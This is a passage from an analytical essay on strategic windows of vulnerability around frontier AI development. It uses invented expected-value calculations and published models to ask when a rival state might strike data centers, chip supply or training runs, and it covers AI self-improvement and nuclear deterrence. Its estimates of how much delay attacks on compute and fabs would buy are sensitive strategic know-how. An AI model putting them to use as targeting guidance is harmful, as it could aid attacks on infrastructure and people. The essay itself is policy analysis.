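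Dispersal can help much sooner, because each new site improves the owner's position a little even if the program never finishes. Suppose a project divides its compute equally among its sites and a rival can destroy ten of them. With ten sites, no compute survives. With 12 sites, 17 percent survives, with 20 half does, and with 40 three-quarters does.

How much this helps depends on how much compute the project needs. If it can continue with a third of its compute, it becomes survivable at 15 sites, but if it needs three-quarters, it stays vulnerable until it has 40. A project that needs nearly all of its compute gets little protection from dispersal until the end of construction. Carter's missile shelters had the same problem. A developer that can continue its training run more slowly after losing compute therefore gains more from each new site than one that would have to stop.

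An owner can add air defenses to sites that are already running, which lowers the chance of a successful attack before any better protection is ready.

Outsiders would have trouble telling when a bunker had started to protect working compute. Epoch AI estimates when an ordinary site starts running from signs such as a finished roof, cooling equipment and power connections. It assumes the site starts running 150 days after the roof is finished unless the images suggest otherwise, and its estimates of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two. An underground hall has no roof to photograph, although it would still need power and a way to remove heat. Governments have better satellites and spies, but a rival could still easily be wrong by a year about when its chance to attack would end.

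### Strike now or wait: an illustrative calculation

A rival unsure whether a project is dangerous has a reason to wait, because it may learn that an attack is unnecessary. A simple calculation shows when a closing window of vulnerability outweighs that reason. The numbers are invented, and only the relationships between them matter.

Let q be the chance that the project is dangerous and V the value of stopping it if it is. Let K be the cost of the retaliation that follows any attack, whether or not the attack works. A strike succeeds with probability s0 now and s1 after hardening. Striking now is worth

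q·s0·V − K.

Suppose that waiting reveals for certain whether the project is dangerous. The rival then attacks only if it is, so waiting is worth

q(s1·V − K),

provided that s1·V is at least K, since otherwise a later attack would not be worth making. Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that striking now is better when

q·V·(s0 − s1) > (1 − q)·K.

The left side is what the rival expects to lose by letting its chance of success fall, and the right side is what it expects to save by not attacking a harmless project.

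Suppose V = 100, K = 30 and s0 = 0.8. If the chance of success will stay at 0.8, the left side of the condition is zero, and the rival should wait unless it is already certain. If the chance will fall to 0.4, the condition becomes 40q > 30(1 − q), so the rival should strike once q is above about 0.43. At q = 0.5, striking now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 5.

| Chance of success after hardening (s1) | Striking now is better if q is above |
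|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never |
| 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 or less | 0.38 |

The table stops changing at 0.3 because, below that level, the rival would not attack later even with proof. Strengthening the bunker further therefore does not increase the pressure to strike early.

The size of the drop matters more here than the level of exposure. If the chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.5, or from 0.7 to 0.3, the threshold is again 0.43. Interim defenses can therefore reduce the pressure to hurry by lowering today's chance of success. If air defenses cut that chance from 0.8 to 0.5 and the later chance is still 0.4, the drop is only 0.1. The rival then needs to be more than 75 percent sure before it hurries.

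The kind of protection affects when a rival has reason to hurry. Suppose a bunker and a dispersal program each cut the rival's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4 over four years, and the rival expects to learn the truth within a year. Dispersal lowers the chance by 0.1 each year, so in any year the rival hurries only if q is above 0.75. With the bunker, the chance stays at 0.8 until the work is finished, so the rival has no reason to hurry for the first three years. In the last year, it hurries only if q is above 0.43. If the rival instead expects proof to take the full four years, both programs give it the same reason to hurry at the start, because its chance would fall to 0.4 before it learned anything.

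The calculation overstates the value of waiting in one respect, because it assumes that intelligence will settle the question, which rarely happens in practice. If the rival learned nothing by waiting, any fall in its chance of success would favor striking now over striking later, as long as a strike was worth making at all. The calculation also leaves out the chance that talks succeed or the project fails by itself, either of which would make waiting more valuable.

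K is probably the number that matters most between nuclear powers. If K exceeds 80 in this example, no strike is worth making, even against a project that is certainly dangerous. Fear of escalation could easily make K that large. V is nearly as uncertain, because destroying data centers only delays a project, and V depends on how long the delay would be.

### A model of how much delay a strike would buy

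A quantitative model published in 2026 tries to answer that for the United States and China. It works with national totals and follows four steps:

1. Choose a milestone, such as an AI that outperforms human AI researchers or a superintelligence, and estimate the "effective compute" needed to reach it. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, so software that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles it.
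2. Forecast each country's compute, using a published projection of global growth and Epoch AI's data on existing sites. China's share starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the author expects tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. Estimate how quickly software improves, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, more compute speeds up the research that makes software more efficient.
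4. Remove some of the compute and see how much later the country reaches the milestone.

The scenarios differ in how much compute the attack destroys, whether it also hits the supply of new chips, whether the attack continues, and whether the victim pools its remaining compute.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50 to 90 percent of the country's existing compute, once | Very little delay |
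| Minimal, chip supply only | Most production of new advanced chips | A peak delay almost ten times as long, if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Existing compute and chip supply together | A similar peak, but the attack stays effective until later |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 percent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

Overall, the author suggests treating such attacks as causing a delay of roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most three years in every scenario.

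The result for data centers is weak because most of the compute a growing industry will ever use has not been installed yet. Suppose a country's compute would double every year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it but leaves future construction on schedule. The country needs about 11 months to regain its pre-attack level. But if the project requires four times the pre-attack compute, the country reaches that level after 27.5 months instead of 24, a delay of three and a half months. If the project requires eight times the pre-attack compute, the delay is less than two months.

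Attacks on chip supply, by contrast, cause the longest delay when most of the chips a project needs are still to be made, and little delay once they are in place. The model's most important finding for the theory of windows is that these attacks therefore do the most damage early, when there is the least evidence that the project is dangerous. By the time a rival has good evidence, the defender has most of the chips it needs, and the rival has to destroy many more sites for a shorter delay.

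Pooling compute after an attack further reduces the delay the attack causes. The author assumes that, in the month of the attack, the government gives the leading company 90 percent of the country's surviving compute and 90 percent of everything built later. The company then stops serving customers, who would otherwise use 37 percent of its frontier compute, and puts all its compute into AI research. In the medium scenario, these changes almost cancel the delay. In the weakest scenarios, they can leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

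In the model, China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, with forces less able to operate at the necessary distance. China also relies heavily on imported chips, so attacking their production would damage its own AI industry. China is therefore less able to use an attack to avoid falling permanently behind, even though it is more likely to fear that outcome.

### How far to trust it

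The model converts a given amount of destruction into delay. It does not estimate the chance of achieving that destruction, and it does not vary hardening, so its results can inform V but not s0 or s1. Still, few other public attempts offer numbers. According to Help Net Security, a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories maps how two countries might build up their own AI capability and degrade each other's, but it includes no numerical simulation.

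Its most doubtful assumption is that the victim keeps building on schedule. The author acknowledges that an attack would frighten private investors and presents the results as a case where the government pays whatever is needed. Events in the Gulf only partly support the worry about investors. One developer stopped investing and Amazon had not restored its service after six months, but sovereign funds and some large companies carried on. The Gulf is also an imperfect comparison, because a company driven out of it can build in Texas, while a country under attack at home has nowhere else to go and a much stronger motive to rebuild.

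In the illustration above, a project that needed four times today's compute lost three and a half months. If the attack also stopped all new construction for a year, the project would lose more than 15 months.

The assumption about pooling is better supported now than it may be later. Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI compute is not in use by the top frontier companies, so there is a large reserve to draw on. Suppose the leading company uses 20 percent of the country's compute and would receive 90 percent of whatever survives an attack. The attack would have to destroy at least 78 percent of the national total to leave the company with less than it started with. But Epoch AI also expects the top companies' share to rise, perhaps greatly, within a few years. If the leader used half the country's compute and still received 90 percent of what survived, an attack that destroyed 45 percent would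 leave it worse off.

Doing all this within a month is also optimistic, because the chips would belong to different companies, sit in different places and run different software. Research teams could use scattered clusters for separate experiments fairly quickly, but a single large training run would need better connections than many of those sites have.

China's share is uncertain enough to change some of the model's results. The starting figure of 14 percent of the world total matches ChinaTalk's central estimate, but ChinaTalk's range runs from about 9 to 24 percent. The model's later figure of 9 percent is at the bottom of that range, so it depends on export controls working well. If they work badly, China would have more compute to fall back on, and the gap between the two countries would be narrower than in the model.

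The software forecast may be the hardest input to check. The delays stay short partly because the project keeps improving its software on the surviving chips, until it needs much less hardware than before. If AI speeds up its own development less than the AI Futures Project expects, the project under attack would have to replace more of the hardware it lost, and the attack would delay it longer. Slower progress would also give a rival less reason to see the project as a threat.

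Given these doubts, the one-to-five-year range is a reasonable guide to the scale of the effect but a poor one for any particular attack. The finding about timing is more reliable because it depends only on compute continuing to accumulate and evidence of danger arriving late, both of which seem likely.

That finding changes what a window would look like, and the earlier calculation can show how. If each year of delay is worth 20, a five-year delay gives V = 100. At K = 30 and s0 = 0.8, a strike that delays the project by less than about 1.9 years is not worthwhile, even if the project is certainly dangerous. Now suppose nobody hardens anything and the chance of success stays at 0.8, but growth in compute cuts the delay a strike would cause from five years to three while the rival waits for proof. Striking now is better than waiting once q is above about 0.48, close to the 0.43 that came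 from halving the chance of success.

Ordinary commercial growth can therefore close a window without anyone building bunkers. The window closes gradually, with no single opening date for a rival to fear, and in the early years few governments would put q close to one half. A government convinced unusually early would be the exception, and it would be acting when the evidence was weakest.

The model's author doubts that the time gained would be worth much even then. After an attack, the victim would see its rival as a serious threat. It would probably move the project into hardened sites under military control and become less willing to share the results. Iraq's nuclear program went underground after the attack on Osirak. The UAE, which had planned one open campus, began looking at smaller, hardened sites after Iran attacked.

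## The weeks before a decisive training run finishes

Building protected compute takes years, but a training run can end within weeks of a rival's first learning about it. The argument that those weeks are unusually dangerous has four premises:

1. A single run will be decisive.
2. A rival can tell that the run is under way and when it will end.
3. Destroying the cluster before the run ends stops the project.
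4. After the run ends it is too late, because the owner can copy the finished weights.

Most of the evidence available in late 2026 counts against these four claims. If all four were true, the end of the run would be a much sharper deadline than the completion of a bunker.

### What the argument predicts

The calculation about hardening also works here, with the same invented numbers. Stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 to the rival, and any attack costs it 30 in retaliation. Suppose an attack has a 0.8 chance of stopping the project until the run ends, and a 0.2 chance afterward, when the attacker would have to destroy every copy of the weights or nearly all the chips that could run them. If q is the rival's confidence that the run is dangerous, attacking before the end is worth

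80q − 30,

which is positive once q passes 0.375. Attacking after the end is worth

20q − 30,

which is negative even if the rival is certain. The rival therefore attacks before the run ends or not at all.

When it attacks depends on when it becomes confident. In this example, evidence about a 12-week run arrives slowly:

| Time | Rival's confidence (q) | Value of attacking then |
|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | 0.10 | −22 |
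| Week 6 | 0.25 | −10 |
| Week 11 | 0.50 | 10 |
| After the run ends | 0.90 | −12 |

An attack is worthwhile only near the end. By the time the rival is almost sure, it has missed its chance.

Hardening forces a rival to strike early on poor evidence or give up the option if protection will be in place before good evidence arrives. A strike on a training run, by contrast, is as likely to succeed on the last day as earlier, so a rival that knows the end date loses nothing by waiting to learn more. Israel had a similar reason to wait until shortly before Osirak received its fuel.

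A rival that doesn't know the end date has a harder choice. Suppose proof will eventually arrive, but there is a chance h that the run finishes first. Waiting is then worth 50q(1 − h), because the rival attacks only if the proof comes in time and shows that the run is dangerous. At q = 0.5, attacking now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 25(1 − h), so the rival waits unless h is above 0.6. At q = 0.8, it attacks now if h is above 0.15. Uncertainty about the date can therefore make governments attack sooner, but mainly those already convinced that the run is dangerous.

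### Whether a single run would be decisive

The strongest argument that a single training run could be decisive is that bigger or better training sometimes produces abilities nobody planned. Researchers track the first stage of training with a measure called pretraining loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats progress on this measure as the key to understanding advances in AI. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's own test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

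OpenAI's loss has also started falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study of the company's figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The estimate comes from joining two straight lines, which would smooth over any sudden jump. But the models' measured capabilities did not accelerate nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

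Much of a model's ability comes from the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Radar Digital reports figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, using an index that Anthropic built from many capability tests. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a larger gap between two OpenAI models with about the same loss, GPT-4o, which scored 127, and o3, which scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. The comparisons are rough because the two companies measure loss on different text and the tests used different settings.

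These results complicate any plan to stop one run. If a rival destroyed a cluster in the last week of pretraining, the developer could still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning, which in o3's case added more than a better pretrained model did. The rival could instead wait for the reinforcement learning to finish, but it would have trouble telling when that was, because that stage has no fixed end.

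The size of a training run is a poor guide to its importance. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan says only "most". Even so, a government that watched only for the largest runs could miss an important one.

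The longer trend also looks like steady growth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. On their mostly software tasks, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer's models can handle tasks about three times as long as a rival's if it is six months ahead, and ten times as long if it is a year ahead. Such a lead could be very valuable, but it would come from several successive models, so destroying one cluster would remove only part of it. The smooth trend doesn't rule out a jump next year, but it gives no particular reason to expect one.

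The leading developer also has close competitors in its own country. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China stopped one American company's run, another might reach the same result a few months later. To prevent the United States from getting there first, China would have to attack several companies and continue until it had caught up.

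A single decisive run therefore looks unlikely on present evidence. A lasting national lead is easier to imagine, but it would build up over many runs, so there would be no obvious week in which to attack.

### Whether a rival could see the end coming

Developers announce some of their plans. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Any government could roughly estimate from this when the run would begin, though not when it would end.

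Even the delay was hard to interpret. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its chips to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Satellite images could not show whether this had happened, because the same chips would be running in the same buildings either way.

Outsiders often learn that a model exists only after its developer has trained it. According to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the best one on sale. A government that relied on public sources would have heard about the August model in December, too late to stop the training run.

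People with special access face limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. A foreign intelligence service would probably see less evidence and have more trouble interpreting it.

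A spy inside the company might give a rival government a better estimate of when the run will finish. But the same spy may also be able to steal the weights, and a state that can copy the model has much less reason to destroy the cluster. Better security could leave the rival both less certain of the date and less able to catch up by theft.

Safety proposals could give rivals a clearer signal. Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. If a company announced that it was about to cross such a limit, the announcement would look much like notice of a dangerous run. The signal might also mislead rivals. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers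 their loss per piece. A rival that compared the raw figures would think Anthropic was much closer to the limit than it was.

### What destroying the cluster would achieve

Suppose a 12-week run loses its cluster to an attack at the end of week 10, and the developer has an up-to-date checkpoint somewhere else. The developer finds other chips with half the computing power of the original cluster. The two remaining weeks of work take four, so the attack delays the model by two weeks plus the time needed to restart.

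More generally, suppose the run has w weeks of work left and the newest surviving checkpoint is a weeks old. The replacement chips work at a fraction f of the original speed, and restarting takes r weeks. The delay is

r + (w + a)/f − w.

An attack in week 10 can cause very different delays depending on what the developer has left:

| What survives the attack | Delay, not counting the restart |
|---|---|
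| Current checkpoint, half the compute | 2 weeks |
| Checkpoint three weeks old, half the compute | 8 weeks |
| Current checkpoint, a tenth of the compute | 18 weeks |
| No checkpoint, half the compute | 22 weeks |
| No checkpoint, a tenth of the compute | 118 weeks |

Restarting the run after an attack could easily take longer than the training that remained. The developer might have to take chips away from paying customers, adapt its software to a different type of chip, or replace engineers who died in the attack. A second attack on the replacement site would add further delay. The developer would also lose more if slow connections kept the surviving chips from working together on one large run.

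The larger the training run, the harder it would be for a developer that lost its cluster to find enough chips elsewhere. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, about 35,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 12 weeks. The largest data center in late 2026 has more than 40 times as much computing power, so the developer could move a run of that size to many other sites. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's delayed run will take about 15 times as many operations, which would need more than 500,000 H100s to finish in 12 weeks. Few sites could replace that many.

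If the developer has a current checkpoint stored elsewhere, an attack does less damage the later it comes. When a 12-week run has to continue on half its compute, an attack at the end of week 2 delays it by ten weeks, while one at the end of week 10 delays it by two. The argument for striking in the last weeks depends on an attack being just as useful then as at the start, which is true only if the developer has no good checkpoint elsewhere.

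These delays are also short compared with what would justify an attack. When each year of delay was worth 20 to the rival, an attack with a 0.8 chance of success had to cause a delay of about 1.9 years to be worthwhile, even against a project that was certainly dangerous. Only the delay in the last row of the table is longer than that, and a developer facing nearly two years of recovery would buy more chips to shorten it. If the developer needed eight weeks to restart with a current checkpoint and half the compute, the total delay would be ten weeks. That would be worth about 4 to the rival, compared with the 30 it would lose by attacking.

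Chinese models are usually several months behind American ones. If the two sides were instead almost level and the first to finish won everything, a delay of weeks could matter far more. A country that expected to finish a month after its rival might care enormously about delaying that rival by ten weeks. Amodei called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial" in the competition among American companies, and Anthropic accepted it voluntarily.

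How long an attack delays the run depends above all on whether a checkpoint survives. Storing a checkpoint elsewhere costs very little compared with a data center, but every extra copy gives spies another chance to steal the model. Anthropic delayed its run partly to improve the security of its weights. If a developer responded to the threat of theft by keeping every checkpoint in one building, an attack on that building would be much more damaging.

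### Whether it is too late once the run ends

A finished model is useful only while it runs on chips. Superintelligence would be most powerful if its owner could run thousands of copies, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, and that would take a great deal of compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). That total includes training and research as well as running models, so it gives only a general sense of how much hardware a leading developer uses. An attack after the run would leave the weights intact but could still limit what the owner did with them.

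Running a model is easier to spread across sites than training one, because each copy can run in a different place. Once the training run ended, an attacker would have to destroy compute across the country to do the damage that a strike on one site might have done earlier. The attacker's chance of success would therefore fall, but perhaps not as low as 0.2.

A smaller fall changes the rival's decision. If the chance fell only to 0.5, an attack after the run would be worth 50q − 30, which is positive once q passes 0.6. A rival that expected to learn the truth soon could wait, because it could still attack if the news was bad. It would attack before the end only if it was more than 50 percent confident, up from 37.5 percent. The end of the run would therefore reduce the danger to the owner but not remove it.

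The owner would also need time to turn a model into military power. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, that states rarely adopt a technology as fast as it advances. Armed forces have to test it, change their doctrine and reorganize, and they would be especially careful before trusting it to disarm a nuclear power. Rivals could use those months to protect their own forces. But he warned that other countries might not see some breakthroughs, such as better analysis of intelligence a state already collects, and so would not know they needed to respond.

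Under Anthropic's new rules, the company plans to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable, according to Lotz. The wait shows that finishing a model and benefiting from it can happen at different times. It does not give an attacker another chance to destroy the weights, though, because they would exist throughout the two weeks.

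Copying also becomes possible more gradually than the argument assumes. A checkpoint from week 10 of a 12-week run already contains most of the training, and the owner can copy it. The commenter on backslashN's post suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic resume pretraining from intermediate versions of a model, and may have released some of those versions as products. If so, a rival that waits for the official end of a run may find that the owner has had a nearly equivalent model for weeks. Finishing the run may not end the danger of war either, since some analysts think the more likely motive is a leader's wish to preserve its monopoly.

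### Whether rapid self-improvement could restore a deadline

The strongest reply is that progress may not stay gradual. If AI starts doing most of the research that improves AI, each model could help build a better one faster, and a small lead could become a very large one within months. A rival would then have limited time to act, even if no single run was decisive.

AI is already speeding up this research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. METR thinks AI's contribution probably explains most of the current pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR puts the speedup at 1.3 to 3 times and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it from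 growing.

Cotra estimates how much faster researchers must be working to produce that result:

1. A model's capabilities depend on the compute used to train it and on the efficiency of the software. If faster software progress alone doubled the overall pace, that progress would have to more than double. Allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the speedup, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
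2. Software progress depends on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute does not increase, progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times, close to this estimate. Cotra writes that if the gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

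The doubling may instead reflect a one-time gain, which would not compound. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because it made the same gain later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise finds that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. Anthropic removed evidence that included METR's reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders cannot easily decide between the two explanations.

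Current models are also weak at some research tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is harder to teach by reinforcement learning than coding or mathematics, because nobody can check the answer quickly. This could slow self-improvement, though models are getting better at open-ended work.

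Rapid AI self-improvement would make compute a more valuable target. In Cotra's simple model, if an attack removed 90 percent of human researchers' experiment compute, software progress would fall to about 32 percent of its former speed (the square root of a tenth). If AI did all the research on the same chips, the attack would also remove 90 percent of the labor, and progress would fall to 10 percent. The developer would also be limited to smaller training runs, where some software improvements help less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this last effect to slow self-improvement only slightly in general, but an attack that destroyed the largest clusters could make the effect larger.

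The deadline would still be much vaguer than the end of a training run. Self-improvement would consist of thousands of experiments and several models over many months, and the developer could spread much of this work across sites. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could keep accelerating even without much larger runs. A rival might therefore see no unusual construction or unusually large run before its own position became much worse.

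That uncertainty gives a government that already believes self-improvement has begun a reason to act early. In the calculation, a rival that was 80 percent confident of this attacked once it saw more than a 15 percent chance of running out of time before it had proof. In late 2026, a government could become that confident by accepting the most alarming public forecasts, but it would have to disregard the evidence that the speedup may have another cause.

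## Would a nuclear-armed rival act on such a window?

Leaders will attack during a window of vulnerability only if they believe waiting would be worse and are willing to accept the consequences. If the target has nuclear weapons, those consequences could include the destruction of the attacker's own cities.

### Preventing a monopoly and keeping one

Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues and ask how it would affect relations between states. They identify variables that make a preventive attack more or less tempting, apply them to AGI, and analyze three scenarios in which the pressure to attack could lead to war. They find that much depends on what leaders believe about AGI.

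They judge war unlikely in absolute terms, partly because so many beliefs would have to coincide and partly because training a model does not look like aggression. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the paper, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". A data center training a dangerous model looks much like one training a customer-service chatbot, so an attacker would have trouble justifying the war to its allies or its own public.

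A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls war unlikely, but its scenarios involve "preventive military action", which also includes attacks short of war. A low chance of war therefore does not necessarily mean a low chance of any attack.

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This could be because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do, and may expect AGI to help it win. A state that is behind has to act on forecasts about a technology nobody has built, against a rival that may be about to become much stronger.

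The earlier calculation, in which an attack is worth q·s·V − K, can illustrate the difference, again with invented numbers.

| | State that is behind | Leader that fears losing its monopoly | Leader that could accept parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (q) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of success (s) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value of stopping the project (V) | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Cost of retaliation (K) | 60 | 40 | 40 |
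| Value of attacking | −36 | 32 | −4 |

The last column is a reason for doubt. A leader that lets its rival catch up loses its superiority but may still be safe, and the United States accepted roughly that outcome when its atomic monopoly ended in 1949. An AGI monopoly would also be hard to keep by force, because the rival could steal the weights or rebuild.

If Burdette and Demelash are right, however, a dangerous period could begin when a decisive training run ends. The follower's data centers would be exposed, and the leader would have to decide whether to attack them before the follower finished its own AGI or moved its compute underground. The follower might therefore run its greatest risk if it started building bunkers just after the leader had pulled ahead.

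Burdette and Demelash released their first version in May 2025, before most of the recent acceleration in AI. Their reasoning is political and does not depend on a date, but faster progress could persuade more leaders that AGI is real and close.

### Whether nuclear weapons make waiting safe

A state that expects its nuclear weapons to keep working has much less to fear from a rival's AGI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that these weapons will keep working.

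Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to destroy some of the other's cities. To escape that threat, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly every enemy weapon or a defense that stopped nearly every one. Fearon thinks neither is achievable, because the other side would respond, and could do so in many ways even without AGI. It could disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, use decoys, and move its weapons unpredictably. If missile defenses became very good, it could find ways to deliver weapons without missiles.

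Fearon also thinks there are limits to what any intelligence can predict. If a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, AGI cannot know the result until the order goes out. A disarming strike would also be a single, very complicated event that nobody could test beforehand. Skeptics of the Soviet threat to American silos made the same point around 1980, even though that attack would have had to destroy only one part of the American arsenal.

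Some reply that a superintelligence might get around any of these obstacles. Fearon answers that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, including at home. Racing to build it would make no sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He concludes that assuming unlimited capabilities is useless for choosing a policy.

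On this view, a state with secure nuclear weapons would remain dangerous to invade and could resist blackmail over its vital interests, however far behind it fell. Nuclear weapons therefore discourage an attack in two ways: they make retaliation more damaging, and they reduce the harm that the attack is meant to prevent. If the second effect cuts V from 100 to 40, a strike with a 0.8 chance of success is worth at most 32, and retaliation damage of 30 would offset nearly all of that.

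Fearon's argument is limited because a government could keep its nuclear deterrent and still lose its allies, its export markets or a dispute over territory. China's leaders, for example, might fear that American AGI would put Taiwan permanently beyond their reach. It is doubtful that they would risk nuclear war over losses of this kind, but they would not see waiting as harmless.

The other difficulty is timing. Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken nuclear forces as deployed today, and that a race to make them secure again would also be dangerous. If a breakthrough took months and the countermeasures took years, the state that was behind would face a window of vulnerability. Armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly, which would give that state more time, but its leaders might not want to rely on this.

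### Mistaken fears

Leaders act on what they believe, so even if Fearon is right, a government that disagrees with him might attack. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, separates the strategic facts from leaders' perceptions of them. The editors conclude that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically infeasible. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in his chapter that a government might feel an overwhelming need to strike first "even with incomplete information".

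The Cuban missile crisis shows that nuclear powers sometimes accept great risks. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a reason to think that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

A state that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would also have a reason to act early. Its weapons would still limit how hard the rival dared to hit back, and it would lose that protection if it waited until they were useless.

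Leaders can exaggerate a future threat, so Fearon's argument does not guarantee peace. But a government that attacked out of mistaken fear would still be exposed to retaliation. Before attacking, a frightened government would have to weigh a disaster that might happen against one it could bring on itself within hours. Leaders can also dismiss a danger that would have justified alarm.

Import AI describes a trap for people who advise governments. Officials who do not understand powerful AI cannot prepare for it, but officials who become convinced of its power may find a preventive attack more attractive. Advice about the durability of nuclear deterrence could therefore matter as much as advice about AI.

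### Delaney's three-premise estimate

Oscar Delaney of IAPS has put numbers on a version of the MAIM argument, in which China threatens or attacks an American project to build superintelligence. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the argument into three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
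2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM works as a restraint, not of the chance of war. The same figures imply a 42 percent chance that China carries out attacks that have the required effect, and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Most of the danger of a large war presumably comes from this last scenario.

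These figures are much less reassuring than Burdette and Demelash's judgment but do not contradict it, because Delaney also counts cyberattacks and secret sabotage, which Delaney considers far more likely than missile strikes.

Delaney calls the premises "largely independent". Multiplying the percentages does not require independence, because each one already assumes that the earlier premises are true. The later percentages do need to account for how each government would try to predict the other, because, as Delaney notes, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

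Suppose the American government is equally likely to be cautious, backing down 80 percent of the time, or stubborn, backing down 40 percent of the time. If China can't tell which it faces, it attacks 60 percent of the time. If it can partly tell, it attacks the cautious government 90 percent of the time and the stubborn one 30 percent, which still averages 60. Most attacks then fall on the cautious government, so the United States backs down after 70 percent of attacks instead of 60. The overall chance of an attack after which the United States backs down rises from 25 to 29 percent, and the chance of one after which it refuses falls from 17 to 13 percent.

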